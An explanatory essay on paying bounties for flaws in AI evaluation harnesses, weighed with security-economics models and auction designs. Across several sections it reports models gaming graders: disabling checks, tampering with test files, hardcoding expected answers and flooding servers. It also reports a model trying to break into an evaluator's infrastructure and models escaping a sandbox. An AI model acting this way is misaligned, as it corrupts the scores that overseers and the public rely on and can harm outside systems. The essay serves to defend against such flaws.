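# Paying to break AI evaluations: bounties for flaws in test harnesses

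## What an evaluation harness is and how it can fail

An evaluation harness is the software that gives an AI model its test tasks, runs the actions the model chooses and records a score. AI companies use these scores to help decide which models to release and with what safeguards. Like any program, a harness can have bugs, and some of them let a model get a score it has not earned. Software companies have long run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay the first person who reports a product flaw that meets published rules. Under a harness bounty, an AI company would likewise pay people who can show that its evaluation gives a wrong result.

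### One coding task from start to finish

In the simplest kind of test, a model answers a question and a script compares its answer with the correct one. In an agent evaluation, the model has tools, so it can read files, run commands, look at the results and try again over many turns. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, calls one problem a task, one attempt at it a trial, and the full record of an attempt a transcript.

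One task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems that OpenAI published in 2024, began as a user's complaint about pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint comes with a program that draws diagrams of other programs, and the user had noticed that it ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers record what kind of value a variable holds. The developers fixed the problem and wrote tests for their fix.

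To turn this into an evaluation, the harness starts a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that the model should not be able to leave. It loads pylint as it stood before the fix and gives the model the text of the complaint. The model explores the code, edits it and submits a change without seeing the developers' tests. The grader, the part of the harness that determines whether the model has solved the task, then runs two sets of tests, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The first set contains tests that fail on the old code and pass once a correct fix is in, and the second contains tests that already passed, to check that the change has broken nothing else. Every test has to pass. The harness records the result, does the same for the other 499 tasks and reports the percentage solved.

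The grader here is a test suite. In other evaluations, a second model marks the work against a written rubric, or a script checks what the agent left in a database. An evaluation harness tests the model together with what engineers call an "agent harness" or scaffold, the separate software that connects the model to its tools.

People decide how a model's score affects its release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* links measurements of this kind to the company's deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

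### Three kinds of fault

The pylint task is broken because its tests load a function by name, `get_annotation`, that the developers happened to add in their fix and the complaint never mentions. A model could repair the diagram program perfectly and still fail because it gave its own function a different name. This is an item fault, meaning a test question or task that is wrong, ambiguous or impossible. When OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that one of its models did not reliably solve, they found material problems in 59.4% of them. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an even clearer case, a mathematical programming puzzle with a huge number of correct answers for the smallest input, of which the test accepted only the pair (20250126, 1).

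A scoring fault, by contrast, lets the harness mark a task as solved when the model has not solved it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one in SWE-bench, the benchmark from which the Verified set was drawn. The tests run in the same environment that the agent's submission has just changed, and the grader accepts whatever report comes out. The harness first restores the original test files, which stops the crudest tampering, but a submission can still alter the reported results by other means. Some scoring faults need no tampering, as when the tests check too little and a partial fix gets full marks.

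A containment fault lets a model reach systems or data outside its sandbox. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a near miss. AISI staff had accidentally misconfigured a hacking exercise so that it had no solution. The model under test ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less securely built system. OpenAI's controls did fail in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models under test got around their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

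One kind of fault can lead to another, as in AISI's near miss, which began with an item fault. When Gabor and colleagues deliberately gave coding agents access to the test files, OpenAI's Codex wrote the expected answers into its program on four of the nine ambiguous problems and one of the 145 sound ones. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the direction of the difference makes sense, because if the grader rejects correct answers, an unintended route may be the only way left to score.

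How much an undeserved pass matters depends on the test. On a coding benchmark, it makes the product look better than it is. On a test of whether a model behaves safely, it could help clear a model that the company should hold back. On a test for dangerous abilities, it overstates the danger. An item fault is worse on that kind of test because it can hide an ability the model has.

### Reward hacking

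Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the test designer did not intend, without doing the task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. *Background*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that developers have to design training tasks carefully, because otherwise a model can settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Evaluators now have the same problem, because an agent that can write and run code has many ways to reach a score.

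The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for the US government. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, its researchers Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it was built, regardless of the model's motive or whether it broke an explicit rule. AISI, another evaluator, instead counts actions that are out of scope or that the rules forbid. CAISI's definition is more useful for repairing a harness, because the flaw is the same whether the model looked for it or came across it by accident.

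Hamin and Edelman distinguish two ways a model can cheat on an evaluation. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer, for instance in a walkthrough published online. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring rule without doing the work. CAISI gives the gap between "fix the issue" and "pass the tests" as the typical case of grader gaming, and found a model that had passed by switching off a check in the code it was supposed to repair. In CVE-Bench, a model must use a known software vulnerability to produce some visible effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. The grader checked only for that effect, and several models overwhelmed the server instead of using the vulnerability.

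Successful cheating was rare in CAISI's logs. It produced a solution in at least 0.3% of the logs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, about the same share on SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. These are lower bounds because the tool that searched the transcripts could miss cases.

### Why debugging is not enough

Even with rates that low, ordinary debugging may not be enough, because the model being tested is also searching for a high score. CAISI saw far more failed attempts than successful ones. All the models it checked on Cybench tried at some point to guess the secret answer, and it never worked. Some edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which also failed because the harness restores those files before grading. So the success rate is low partly because somebody had already closed some of the holes. CVE-Bench still had holes, and several models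 found the same ones.

A flaw that an engineer would probably miss in testing can be likely to turn up in a large evaluation. Suppose a loophole appears in one run out of a thousand. An engineer who tries the harness fifty times has about a 5% chance of seeing it. An evaluation of 500 tasks with five trials each makes 2,500 runs, and if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.999^2500, or about 92%. One hit hardly changes an average score, so many scoring faults would not matter much at this rate, but a single hit may be enough to cause a serious problem if the fault is in containment. A scoring fault matters much more if it is in the grader and works on every task, or if the company also trains on similar tasks, because training makes rewarded behaviour more common. OpenAI reported rising rates of probing for hidden files and evaluation code during one 2026 training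 run, and said that training had then reinforced the behaviour.

People also tend to start debugging from failures, so they can miss scoring faults that produce undeserved passes. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found problems including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. People are likely to question a bad score from a good model, but an undeserved pass looks like progress, so nobody has an obvious reason to read the transcript.

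Evaluators can sometimes catch cheating afterwards. AISI reads transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and believes that no successful cheating has slipped into them. Asking the model does not work well, because the models AISI questioned described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. Even when evaluators detect cheating, they still have to decide how to score the affected runs. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, caught a lot of cheating when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) if it excluded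 the affected runs. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. NIST cites an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear link between capability and the rate of attempts in its hacking tests, and suspects that training methods matter more. Even if the rate does not rise, there is still a case for attacking harnesses, because a more capable model that tries equally often can exploit flaws that its predecessor could not.

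Debugging a harness establishes that a correct solution passes, and Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for each task to prove it. An attacker looks for anything else that passes. Wang and colleagues built an automated tool that looks for the highest score available without doing any of the tasks, and it produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks they tried. AISI's *Incident Report* on a later episode takes a similar position on containment, arguing that a sandbox should contain the model even when it does test the boundaries.

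### What existing bounties pay for

AI companies already pay outsiders to attack their systems, but mostly not their evaluation harnesses. The best-known AI bounties are for getting past a model's refusals. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions in a set. Participation was by invitation, under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited similar attacks on its classifiers, the filters that guard a model against jailbreaks.

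Other bounties cover products. OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March to pay for reports of flaws that let an attacker, for example, hijack a customer's agent with planted text or extract the company's proprietary information. It excludes jailbreaks and leaves conventional security holes to a separate programme. Its list of scenarios does not include evaluation harnesses, although OpenAI may reward unlisted flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm.

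A harness bounty would pay for a harness exploit, a repeatable way to get an undeserved score or to leave the sandbox. Some security programmes might also accept containment faults, since these are security holes. The difference from other bounties is clearer for scoring faults. Suppose a company reports that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, but the grader has been counting some harmful answers as refusals. A jailbreak hunter might well extract a harmful answer and collect the reward, but the company would fix the prompt that worked without revising the 99% figure. A report on the grader would cast doubt on that figure and on every earlier one from the same harness.

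### Who relies on the scores

According to the trade publication R&D World, companies put benchmark results in press releases, investors use them to justify valuations, and engineers use them to choose a model. Most outside readers of these results cannot inspect the harness, but some firms that rank models do examine the tests. Artificial Analysis dropped the coding test SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified but has since withdrawn the recommendation.

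Governments also run their own tests. NIST announced that CAISI has agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated terms. Official and independent evaluators are also prone to these failures. AISI's hacking exercise was misconfigured, the CVE-Bench loopholes turned up in CAISI's logs, and METR could not settle on a number.

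How much should a company spend on attacking its own evaluation harness? Should the attackers be its staff, hired contractors, outside evaluators with access inside the company, or anyone who wants to try? And would paying outsiders for working exploits add assurance? Assurance here is justified confidence, open to others' inspection, that a test result means what the company says it means.

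## How much to spend: security investment models

Economists who study computer security treat it much like any other purchase, and recommend spending on it until the next dollar would save less than a dollar. Gordon and Loeb (2002) expressed this rule as a short mathematical model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, and researchers were still extending the model in 2025. Gordon and Loeb had customer lists and strategic plans in mind, but they suggest that the model could also guide the protection of other assets. It could reasonably be applied to an evaluation harness, because a company can pay people to look for flaws in the harness, and the flaws they miss can cost somebody money.

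### From potential loss to a budget

Let λ be the loss if a breach happens, t the probability that somebody attempts one, and v the vulnerability, meaning the probability that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing more on protection. Gordon and Loeb hold t fixed because a company usually has more control over its own weaknesses than over its attackers. They define the potential loss as L = tλ, so with no extra spending the company expects to lose vL.

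In a harness, a breach would occur when a model exploits a flaw, nobody at the company notices, and the exploit changes a result the company acts on. The attacker is normally the model under test.

Spending z dollars lowers the probability of a breach from v to S(z,v), the breach function. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers it, that each dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum brings it to zero. The net benefit of spending z is then

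[v − S(z,v)]L − z

or the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent. It is greatest where the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which in calculus terms means −∂S/∂z × L = 1.

Calculating a figure from this model requires a specific breach function. One of the two families that Gordon and Loeb analyse is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β describe how productive the spending is. A hypothetical example uses β = 1, α = 0.00001 per dollar, v = 0.5 and L = $20 million. L could represent $25 million of damage multiplied by an 80% chance that some model tries the route. With β = 1, the first 1/α dollars halve the probability of a breach, so spending $100,000 lowers it from 50% to 25%.

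For this family, the optimal budget is [(vβαL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α. In the example, this is (√100 − 1)/0.00001, or $900,000. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) makes the optimum easy to see by treating the same problem as minimising the sum of spending and expected loss.

| Spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss | Saving from the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
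| $0 | 50% | $10m | $10m | $100 |
| $100,000 | 25% | $5m | $5.1m | $25 |
| $400,000 | 10% | $2m | $2.4m | $4 |
| $900,000 | 5% | $1m | $1.9m | $1 |
| $1,900,000 | 2.5% | $0.5m | $2.4m | $0.25 |

Spending $900,000, or 9% of the $10 million the company would otherwise expect to lose, leaves a 5% chance of a breach. Halving that chance again would cost another $1 million and reduce the expected loss by only $500,000, so a company that follows the rule knowingly accepts some risk. The optimal budget grows more slowly than the potential loss. If the company reused the harness for four such releases and L rose to $80 million, the optimal budget would be $1.9 million, a little more than double.

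### Is 37% a ceiling?

The best-known result in Gordon and Loeb's paper is that optimal spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. They proved it for two families of breach function, the one above and S = v^(αz+1). The 37% is a maximum, not a target. With β = 1 in the family above, optimal spending peaks at 25% of the expected loss.

Under S = v^(αz+1), protecting a very vulnerable system can be a waste of money. With α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, the optimal budget is zero if v is below about 0.1, because the system is already fairly safe, or above about 0.7, because protection costs too much for what it achieves. A public benchmark whose answers are widely available online may be too vulnerable to be worth defending, and the company might do better to replace it.

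The ceiling does not hold for every breach function that meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, a question they had left open. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Willemson constructed a function, S = v(1 − z/b)^k, under which a finite budget b removes the risk altogether. Optimal spending can then approach 50% of the expected loss, and a small change to the function's tail makes it satisfy the original assumptions without losing the result. Without a technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, the share can come arbitrarily close to 100%. For example, if risk falls in nearly a straight line, so that every dollar removes slightly more than a dollar of expected loss, the company should keep spending until no risk is left, which takes almost the full expected loss.

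The ceiling does hold for a large class of functions. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a budgeting tool based on Gordon and Loeb's work, reports a later proof for breach functions that are log-convex, meaning that the logarithm of S is convex in z. For these functions, no extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by a larger percentage than the dollar before it.

A short proof starts from the optimal budget z, where the slope of S is −1/L. Because ln S is convex, it lies on or above its tangent at z, so ln v ≥ ln S + z/(LS). Rearranging gives z/(vL) ≤ r ln(1/r), where r = S/v is the share of the original risk that remains. For any r, r ln(1/r) is at most 1/e.

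The ceiling probably holds for harness flaws if testers find the obvious ones quickly and each later one takes longer. It could fail if most of the risk remains until the last flaws are fixed. A grader with five known exploits may be almost as easy to cheat after the company has fixed four of them, in which case the fifth fix removes more risk than the other four together.

Gordon and Loeb also treat the attacker as a fixed probability. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models a rational attacker instead. It finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss, and that the Gordon–Loeb budgets are too low over broad ranges of vulnerability. An AI model under test gets many attempts, and training can reinforce whichever ones score, though the model does not weigh costs against profits as a criminal would.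 *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes a different assumption by letting attacks arrive in clusters, which is closer to what happens in an evaluation, where several models can find the same loophole.

Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophic losses, which is the most important limitation for safety tests. They assume a firm that cares only about average outcomes, and they consider this unrealistic when the possible loss is immense. A more cautious firm would spend more. The exclusion hardly matters for a coding benchmark, but a company should not use 37% as a ceiling on spending for a test of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon.

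### When other people bear the loss

Suppose the company bears only a fifth of the $20 million loss in the example, instead of all of it, and customers, the public and others who relied on the score bear the rest. The company's L is then $4 million, so its optimal budget falls from $900,000 to about $347,000, and the remaining chance of a breach rises from 5% to about 11%. Compared with spending $900,000, the smaller budget lowers the company's expected cost, including its share of the breach loss, by about $306,000, but raises everyone else's expected loss by about $990,000.

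In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people outside the decision. The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that bad incentives explain insecure systems at least as well as bad technology does. He and Tyler Moore developed the argument in *Science* in 2006, writing that a system is prone to fail when the people who guard it don't suffer from its failure.

Harness flaws may be an extreme case, because an undeserved pass can attract customers or let the company release a product sooner. The company's private loss could therefore be tiny even where the public loss is large. With the numbers above, its optimal budget is zero if it bears 1% of the loss or less. The company has much stronger incentives to find faults that hurt it directly, such as a grader that rejects correct answers or delays a launch by overstating the danger, so left to itself it will probably put more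 effort into finding those.

Reputation pushes the other way, since a company that has to withdraw a safety claim may lose customers or attract regulators. But this happens only if somebody discovers the fault, and most outsiders cannot inspect the harness. A public bounty would make discovery more likely, which could lead the company to spend more on its harness but also gives it a reason not to offer the bounty.

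Start-up costs widen the gap between what is worth doing for the company and what is worth doing for everyone. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm already has some security staff, so extra work has no fixed cost. But a bounty programme does have fixed costs, because it needs rules, a copy of the harness that outsiders can attack, and people to check the reports. In the example, a company that bears a fifth of the loss would pay at most about $1.2 million in fixed costs. If it bore the whole loss, it would pay up to $8.1 million.

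### When waiting is rational

Böhme and Moore (2010) instead attribute low security spending to defenders not knowing where to spend. In their "iterated weakest link" model, a defender faces 25 possible attacks and can pay to block each one. In every round, the attacker uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable. The attacker knows exactly what each attack costs, while the defender has only a rough idea.

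British banks had this problem when they introduced PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell as expected, but fraudsters moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases without a physical card much faster than the banks had foreseen.

In Böhme and Moore's main example, a successful attack on a $1 million asset costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack costs the attacker about $15,000, and each one after that costs $1,000 more than the last. A defender who knows these figures blocks the eleven cheapest attacks and suffers none. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, the twelfth attack would be unprofitable, because it would cost about $26,000 and gain $25,000.

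The result depends heavily on the uncertainty about attack costs (σ in Böhme and Moore's model). At σ = 1, a defender who can invest only once blocks twelve attacks as a precaution. At σ = 4, the same defender blocks none, because money spent on any particular defence is too likely to miss the weak link, and suffers an attack in every round. A defender who can add protection after each attack does much better. At σ = 4, this defender blocks seven attacks in advance, fixes others as they occur, and suffers attacks in only 15.7% of rounds. At σ = 1, this defender blocks nine in advance and suffers more attacks than the one who invests only once (6.1% of rounds against 2.4%), but gets a higher return on the security budget (52.8% against 31.2%).

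So it can be rational to leave some holes open and fix only the ones that attackers use. Patching a grader after somebody spots a suspicious transcript is the same strategy. The strategy works in the example because each attack costs only 2.5% of the asset's value, and the defender sees every attack and has time to repair the hole before the next round.

A release decision may meet none of those conditions. Perhaps nobody will ever read the transcript in which a model got an undeserved pass. A single decision may cause a large loss. Repairing the harness does not undo the release, which is especially hard to reverse if the company has published the model's weights, because anyone can copy them.

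Poor detection can make waiting for an exploit more expensive than searching for the flaw in advance. Suppose that each round with an open flaw costs $25,000 and that the defender notices the exploit with probability d in each round. The flaw then stays open for 1/d rounds on average, so waiting costs an average of $25,000/d. A defender who always notices loses $25,000, while one who notices a tenth of the time loses $250,000 on average. If finding the flaw in advance would have cost $100,000, waiting is the better choice only for the first defender.

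Waiting still makes sense for much evaluation work. During development, a company may run the same coding benchmark every day, and an inflated score does little harm if an engineer reads the transcripts the next day. Waiting becomes a problem when the score is used to support a release before anyone has read the transcripts.

A company can also get most of the benefit of waiting, without the risk, by paying people to attack its harness before it decides how much to invest. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) applies the iterated weakest link model to the security work developers do before releasing a product, which it treats as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty about flaws while raising the attacker's costs. On this view, a company that attacks its own harness mainly learns where the weak link is, and repairs come afterwards. Böhme and Moore's figures suggest that this knowledge could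 be worth a lot to a defender with only one chance to invest, who gives up at σ = 4 but earns a return of 31.2% at σ = 1.

Böhme and Moore count only the defender's private costs and say that public policy may need to make up for harm to others. A harness owner may therefore underinvest both because it does not know where the flaws are and because the flaws harm other people.

### What a company would have to estimate

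To apply these models to a real harness, a company needs a figure for the loss, which depends on what goes wrong. If a safety test gives a false pass, the loss is the harm the released model does that a correct result would have prevented. A false alarm delays the release, and the company could estimate that loss fairly well from the revenue it expects each week. The loss from a sandbox escape could range from an afternoon of cleanup to the damage from a break-in at another firm. The false pass is probably the hardest of these to put a figure on, and nobody appears to have published an estimate.

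There is more evidence on how often models try to cheat and how often they succeed. CAISI's transcript searches give lower bounds on the rate of successful cheating for several benchmarks, but the rates could be quite different for the next model or for a harness nobody has searched. Wang and colleagues' tool found a working exploit in all ten benchmarks it attacked. That suggests the vulnerability, v, of a public benchmark is close to 1 against a determined attacker, though not necessarily against an ordinary model trying to solve the task.

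The least-known input is α, the productivity of the spending, and the optimal budget depends heavily on it. In the example, $100,000 of work halves the risk. If halving the risk took $1 million, the optimal budget would rise to about $2.2 million and still leave a 16% chance of a breach. If it took only $10,000, a budget of about $306,000 would bring the chance below 2%. If it took $10 million, the company should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save no more than a dollar. A low budget can therefore mean either that flaws are cheap to find or that they are too expensive to be worth finding.

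A company could estimate α by recording how many new flaws its testers find in each hour of work and measuring how quickly that number falls. Nobody appears to have published such data for an evaluation harness. Testers probably find flaws quickly at first. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Running such an agent costs almost nothing, so the first few dollars of testing would have exposed that flaw. The rate of discovery later in testing matters more for the budget, because the company must then decide whether to stop.

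### What evaluations and training environments cost

Published prices at least indicate the scale of the budget. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports running 21,730 agent attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 an attempt. Running everything eight times to measure the agents' consistency would cost roughly $320,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Costs vary widely between benchmarks. One agent's run through GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829, and a full run of PaperBench, in which an agent must replicate twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500.

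The sensible budget depends on what the company does with the scores. The $900,000 in the example would pay for the whole leaderboard 22 times over, which would be far too much if the only thing at stake were the cost of running the tests again.

Companies spend much more on training environments, the simulated workplaces in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. A training environment has much the same parts as an evaluation harness, including a grader, and companies sometimes use one environment for both training and evaluation. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment vendors and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. They reported that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, with rare ones at $20,000, and that contracts often came to six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much.

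The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that copies of websites cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI had bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complicated product such as Slack.

Estimates of total spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments, and expected rapid growth. According to a Forbes figure repeated in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the six largest Chinese labs pay American data vendors about $500 million a year, but this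 covers much more than environments. None of these figures shows how much is spent on attacking the graders.

Whatever the true total, a large AI company could easily afford the budgets in this section. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, it spent $900,000 about every twelve minutes.

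Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality in an environment, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". One would expect this effort if incentives drive it, because a company that trains its model in a flawed environment wastes its own compute and can teach the model to cheat, so it bears much of the loss.

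In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) show how to price wasted compute. They assume 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) per attempt and $15 per million tokens. Each task then uses $480 of compute per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. They work for Mechanize, which sells environments and would benefit from larger task budgets. They also price tokens at what customers pay, arguing that the company could have sold the same compute, but that price may well exceed the cost of producing the tokens.

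Suppose one task in ten had a grader so easy to cheat that the compute spent on that task was worthless. The expected waste would be $240 per task, and the 37% ceiling would limit spending on finding and fixing the flaws to about $88 per task, or $880,000 for 10,000 tasks. The true figure could be much higher, because this estimate includes only the compute and not the damage from a model that has learned to cheat.

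## What a bounty buys and what an unclaimed one shows

A company that spends $900,000 attacking its own harness probably ends up with a better one than a company that spends nothing, but customers cannot tell from the published scores which harness is better. A bounty might help. It buys reports of flaws, and if the reports stop, that may also give outsiders some evidence about how many flaws are left.

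### Buyers who cannot see quality

The economist George Akerlof described the customer's problem using second-hand cars, and Anderson and Moore apply his example to software in *The Economics of Information Security*. A town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones ("lemons"), worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who could get either might offer $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls to about $1,000. Software buyers can't check claims about security either, and often the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is. Buyers therefore won't pay extra for security, and vendors have little reason to invest in it.

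Test quality is just as hard to sell. A customer might pay more for a model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests, but a carefully built harness and a carelessly built one can both produce that score.

Outside certification is an imperfect remedy because it can attract the wrong companies. Anderson and Moore cite research that found about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of the websites that one large vendor had certified. Dubious sites had more to gain from a certificate.

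A bounty could be a better signal because it costs a company more if its harness is bad. Suppose two companies each offer $20,000 per exploit. If hunters find one exploit in the first company's harness and twenty in the second's, the first pays $20,000 and the second pays $400,000. But if the reward is too low to attract anyone, or the rules exclude the most likely flaws, the second company can make the same offer as the first and pay almost nothing.

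### The cost to break a system

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring a system's security by the cost to break it, the least that anyone would expect to spend to find and exploit a flaw. Cryptographers already judge ciphers this way, by estimating the cost of an attack with the cheapest equipment and the best known methods. On this view, a system that costs $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief, as long as the thief cannot reuse the attack on ten or more victims.

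A company can put a lower bound on this cost by offering a reward for every new flaw and fixing each one until the reports stop. If a $20,000 reward then goes unclaimed, presumably nobody expects to find another flaw for less than that. Buying a working exploit gives an upper bound, since a criminal could have bought it for the same price. A company can buy an exploit for a competitor's product without the competitor's consent. Schechter argues that if the lower bound for the company's own product is above the upper bound for the competitor's, the company has shown that its product is more secure, at least until the competitor fixes the flaw.

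Criminal sales sometimes reveal an upper bound on what an attacker must pay for an exploit. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) quotes a security researcher who said that Russian hackers had sold an exploit for a flaw in Windows for $4,000. Finding the flaw may have cost much more, since the sellers could sell the exploit to many buyers, but an attacker needed to pay only $4,000. The upper bound is probably very low for many public benchmarks, now that Wang and colleagues' automated tool has produced exploits for all ten that it attacked.

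A fixed reward can be an expensive way to measure the cost to break, because a company that sets it too high overpays for every flaw. Schechter therefore suggests starting low and raising the reward over time. The hunter who can find a flaw most cheaply cannot wait long for a higher reward, because someone else will claim it once it exceeds their own costs. The latest reward paid is then an estimate of the current cost to break.

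The lower bound holds only if hunters know about the offer, have access to the system and judge their own costs reasonably well, and if the company fixes everything they report. Hunters who find a flaw must also prefer the reward to anything else they could gain from it. There may be few criminal buyers for a way to fool a grader, but a developer whose model ranks higher because of a flaw could value that flaw far above the reward.

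The reasoning also fits criminals better than it fits a model under test, which may happen on a flaw without extra effort while trying to finish a task. An unclaimed $20,000 bounty is therefore evidence about how obvious the remaining flaws are to skilled people. It does not show that a model would need $20,000 worth of effort to cheat.

### The bounty as an auction

In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) reinterpreted Schechter's rising reward as a reverse Dutch auction. In a Dutch auction, the seller starts with a high price and lowers it until somebody buys. In the reverse version, a single buyer, the company, starts with a low offer and raises it until a hunter who has found a flaw accepts. The reward then returns to its starting level. In Ozment's example, it starts at $100 and rises by $1 an hour (his text says a day, but his sums use hours), so it reaches $436 after 14 days without a claim.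 Minor faults earn a fraction of the current reward.

This design makes the budget fairly easy to forecast. If the reward starts at R₀ and rises by r an hour for t hours, and hunters claim it in full v times, the company pays at most rt + vR₀. For example, a 90-day auction that starts at $1,000, rises by $10 an hour and attracts 15 claims would cost no more than $36,600.

According to auction theory, the common types of auction produce the same average price if four conditions hold:

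- Bidders are neutral about risk.
- Each bidder's valuation is private and independent of the others'.
- All valuations come from the same probability distribution.
- The auctioneer's only gain or loss comes from the bids.

Ozment thinks the condition about a common distribution fails because hunters live in countries with very different wages, so the company may overpay. He still prefers the rising reward because an offer is always open, so anyone who learns of a flaw can sell it to the company without waiting for the next round of bids.

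Hunters could also agree to hold back their reports until the reward rises. Ozment would keep the number of hunters secret, so that no group can be sure nobody else is hunting. He also stresses attracting more hunters, citing a result that one additional bidder can be worth more than fine-tuning an auction's minimum price and entry fees. Because hunters must learn a product before they can find flaws in it, he recommends high rewards at the start and a commitment not to end the auction early.

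The company could also cheat by planting a flaw and having an intermediary report it, which would reset a reward that had grown uncomfortably large. An employee could plant one for a friend outside the company to report. Ozment wants a trusted third party to verify the reports and hold the prize money, although he admits that this would not fully prevent collusion between employees and hunters. A harness needs such a third party at least as much as ordinary software does, because the company that writes the harness may also benefit from an inflated score.

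### Other ways to price a flaw

Rainer Böhme compared several kinds of vulnerability market in a 2006 paper. Financial Cryptography lists bounties, auctions, brokers, exploit derivatives and insurance among them. Brokers buy reports of flaws and share them with subscribers, whose annual fees were more than ten times the reward for a report. Anderson and Moore note that brokers do not publish their prices, so broker markets give the public little information about security.

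Exploit derivatives are paired contracts. One might pay $100 if somebody finds a flaw in a program by the end of the year, and the other $100 if nobody does. If the first trades at $30, traders put the chance of a discovery at roughly 30%. Böhme favoured both derivatives and insurance, but thought derivatives would give more timely information and have lower transaction costs than insurance.

A derivatives market would need informed traders, enough trading to make the price meaningful, and an agreed test of what counts as a flaw. Insurers would need to assess each customer's risk and would want claims that don't all arrive at once. Anderson and Moore blame the thin market for cyber-insurance partly on attacks that hit many firms through the same software. One fault in a popular harness could likewise undermine the results of everyone who uses it.

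The price of a derivative would also be a forecast of whether somebody will find a flaw, which depends on how hard people look. A contract on a harness that nobody bothers to attack could trade at $2 even if the harness has many flaws. Interpreting either that price or an unclaimed bounty requires knowing how much searching the reward would cause.

### The hunter's calculation

A hunter's expected profit is the reward times the chance of being the first to report a valid flaw, minus the cost of the search. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 60% chance that a harness has one serious flaw. A thorough search costs a hunter $1,000 worth of time and has a 20% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Hunters search independently, and if several find the flaw, each is equally likely to be first.

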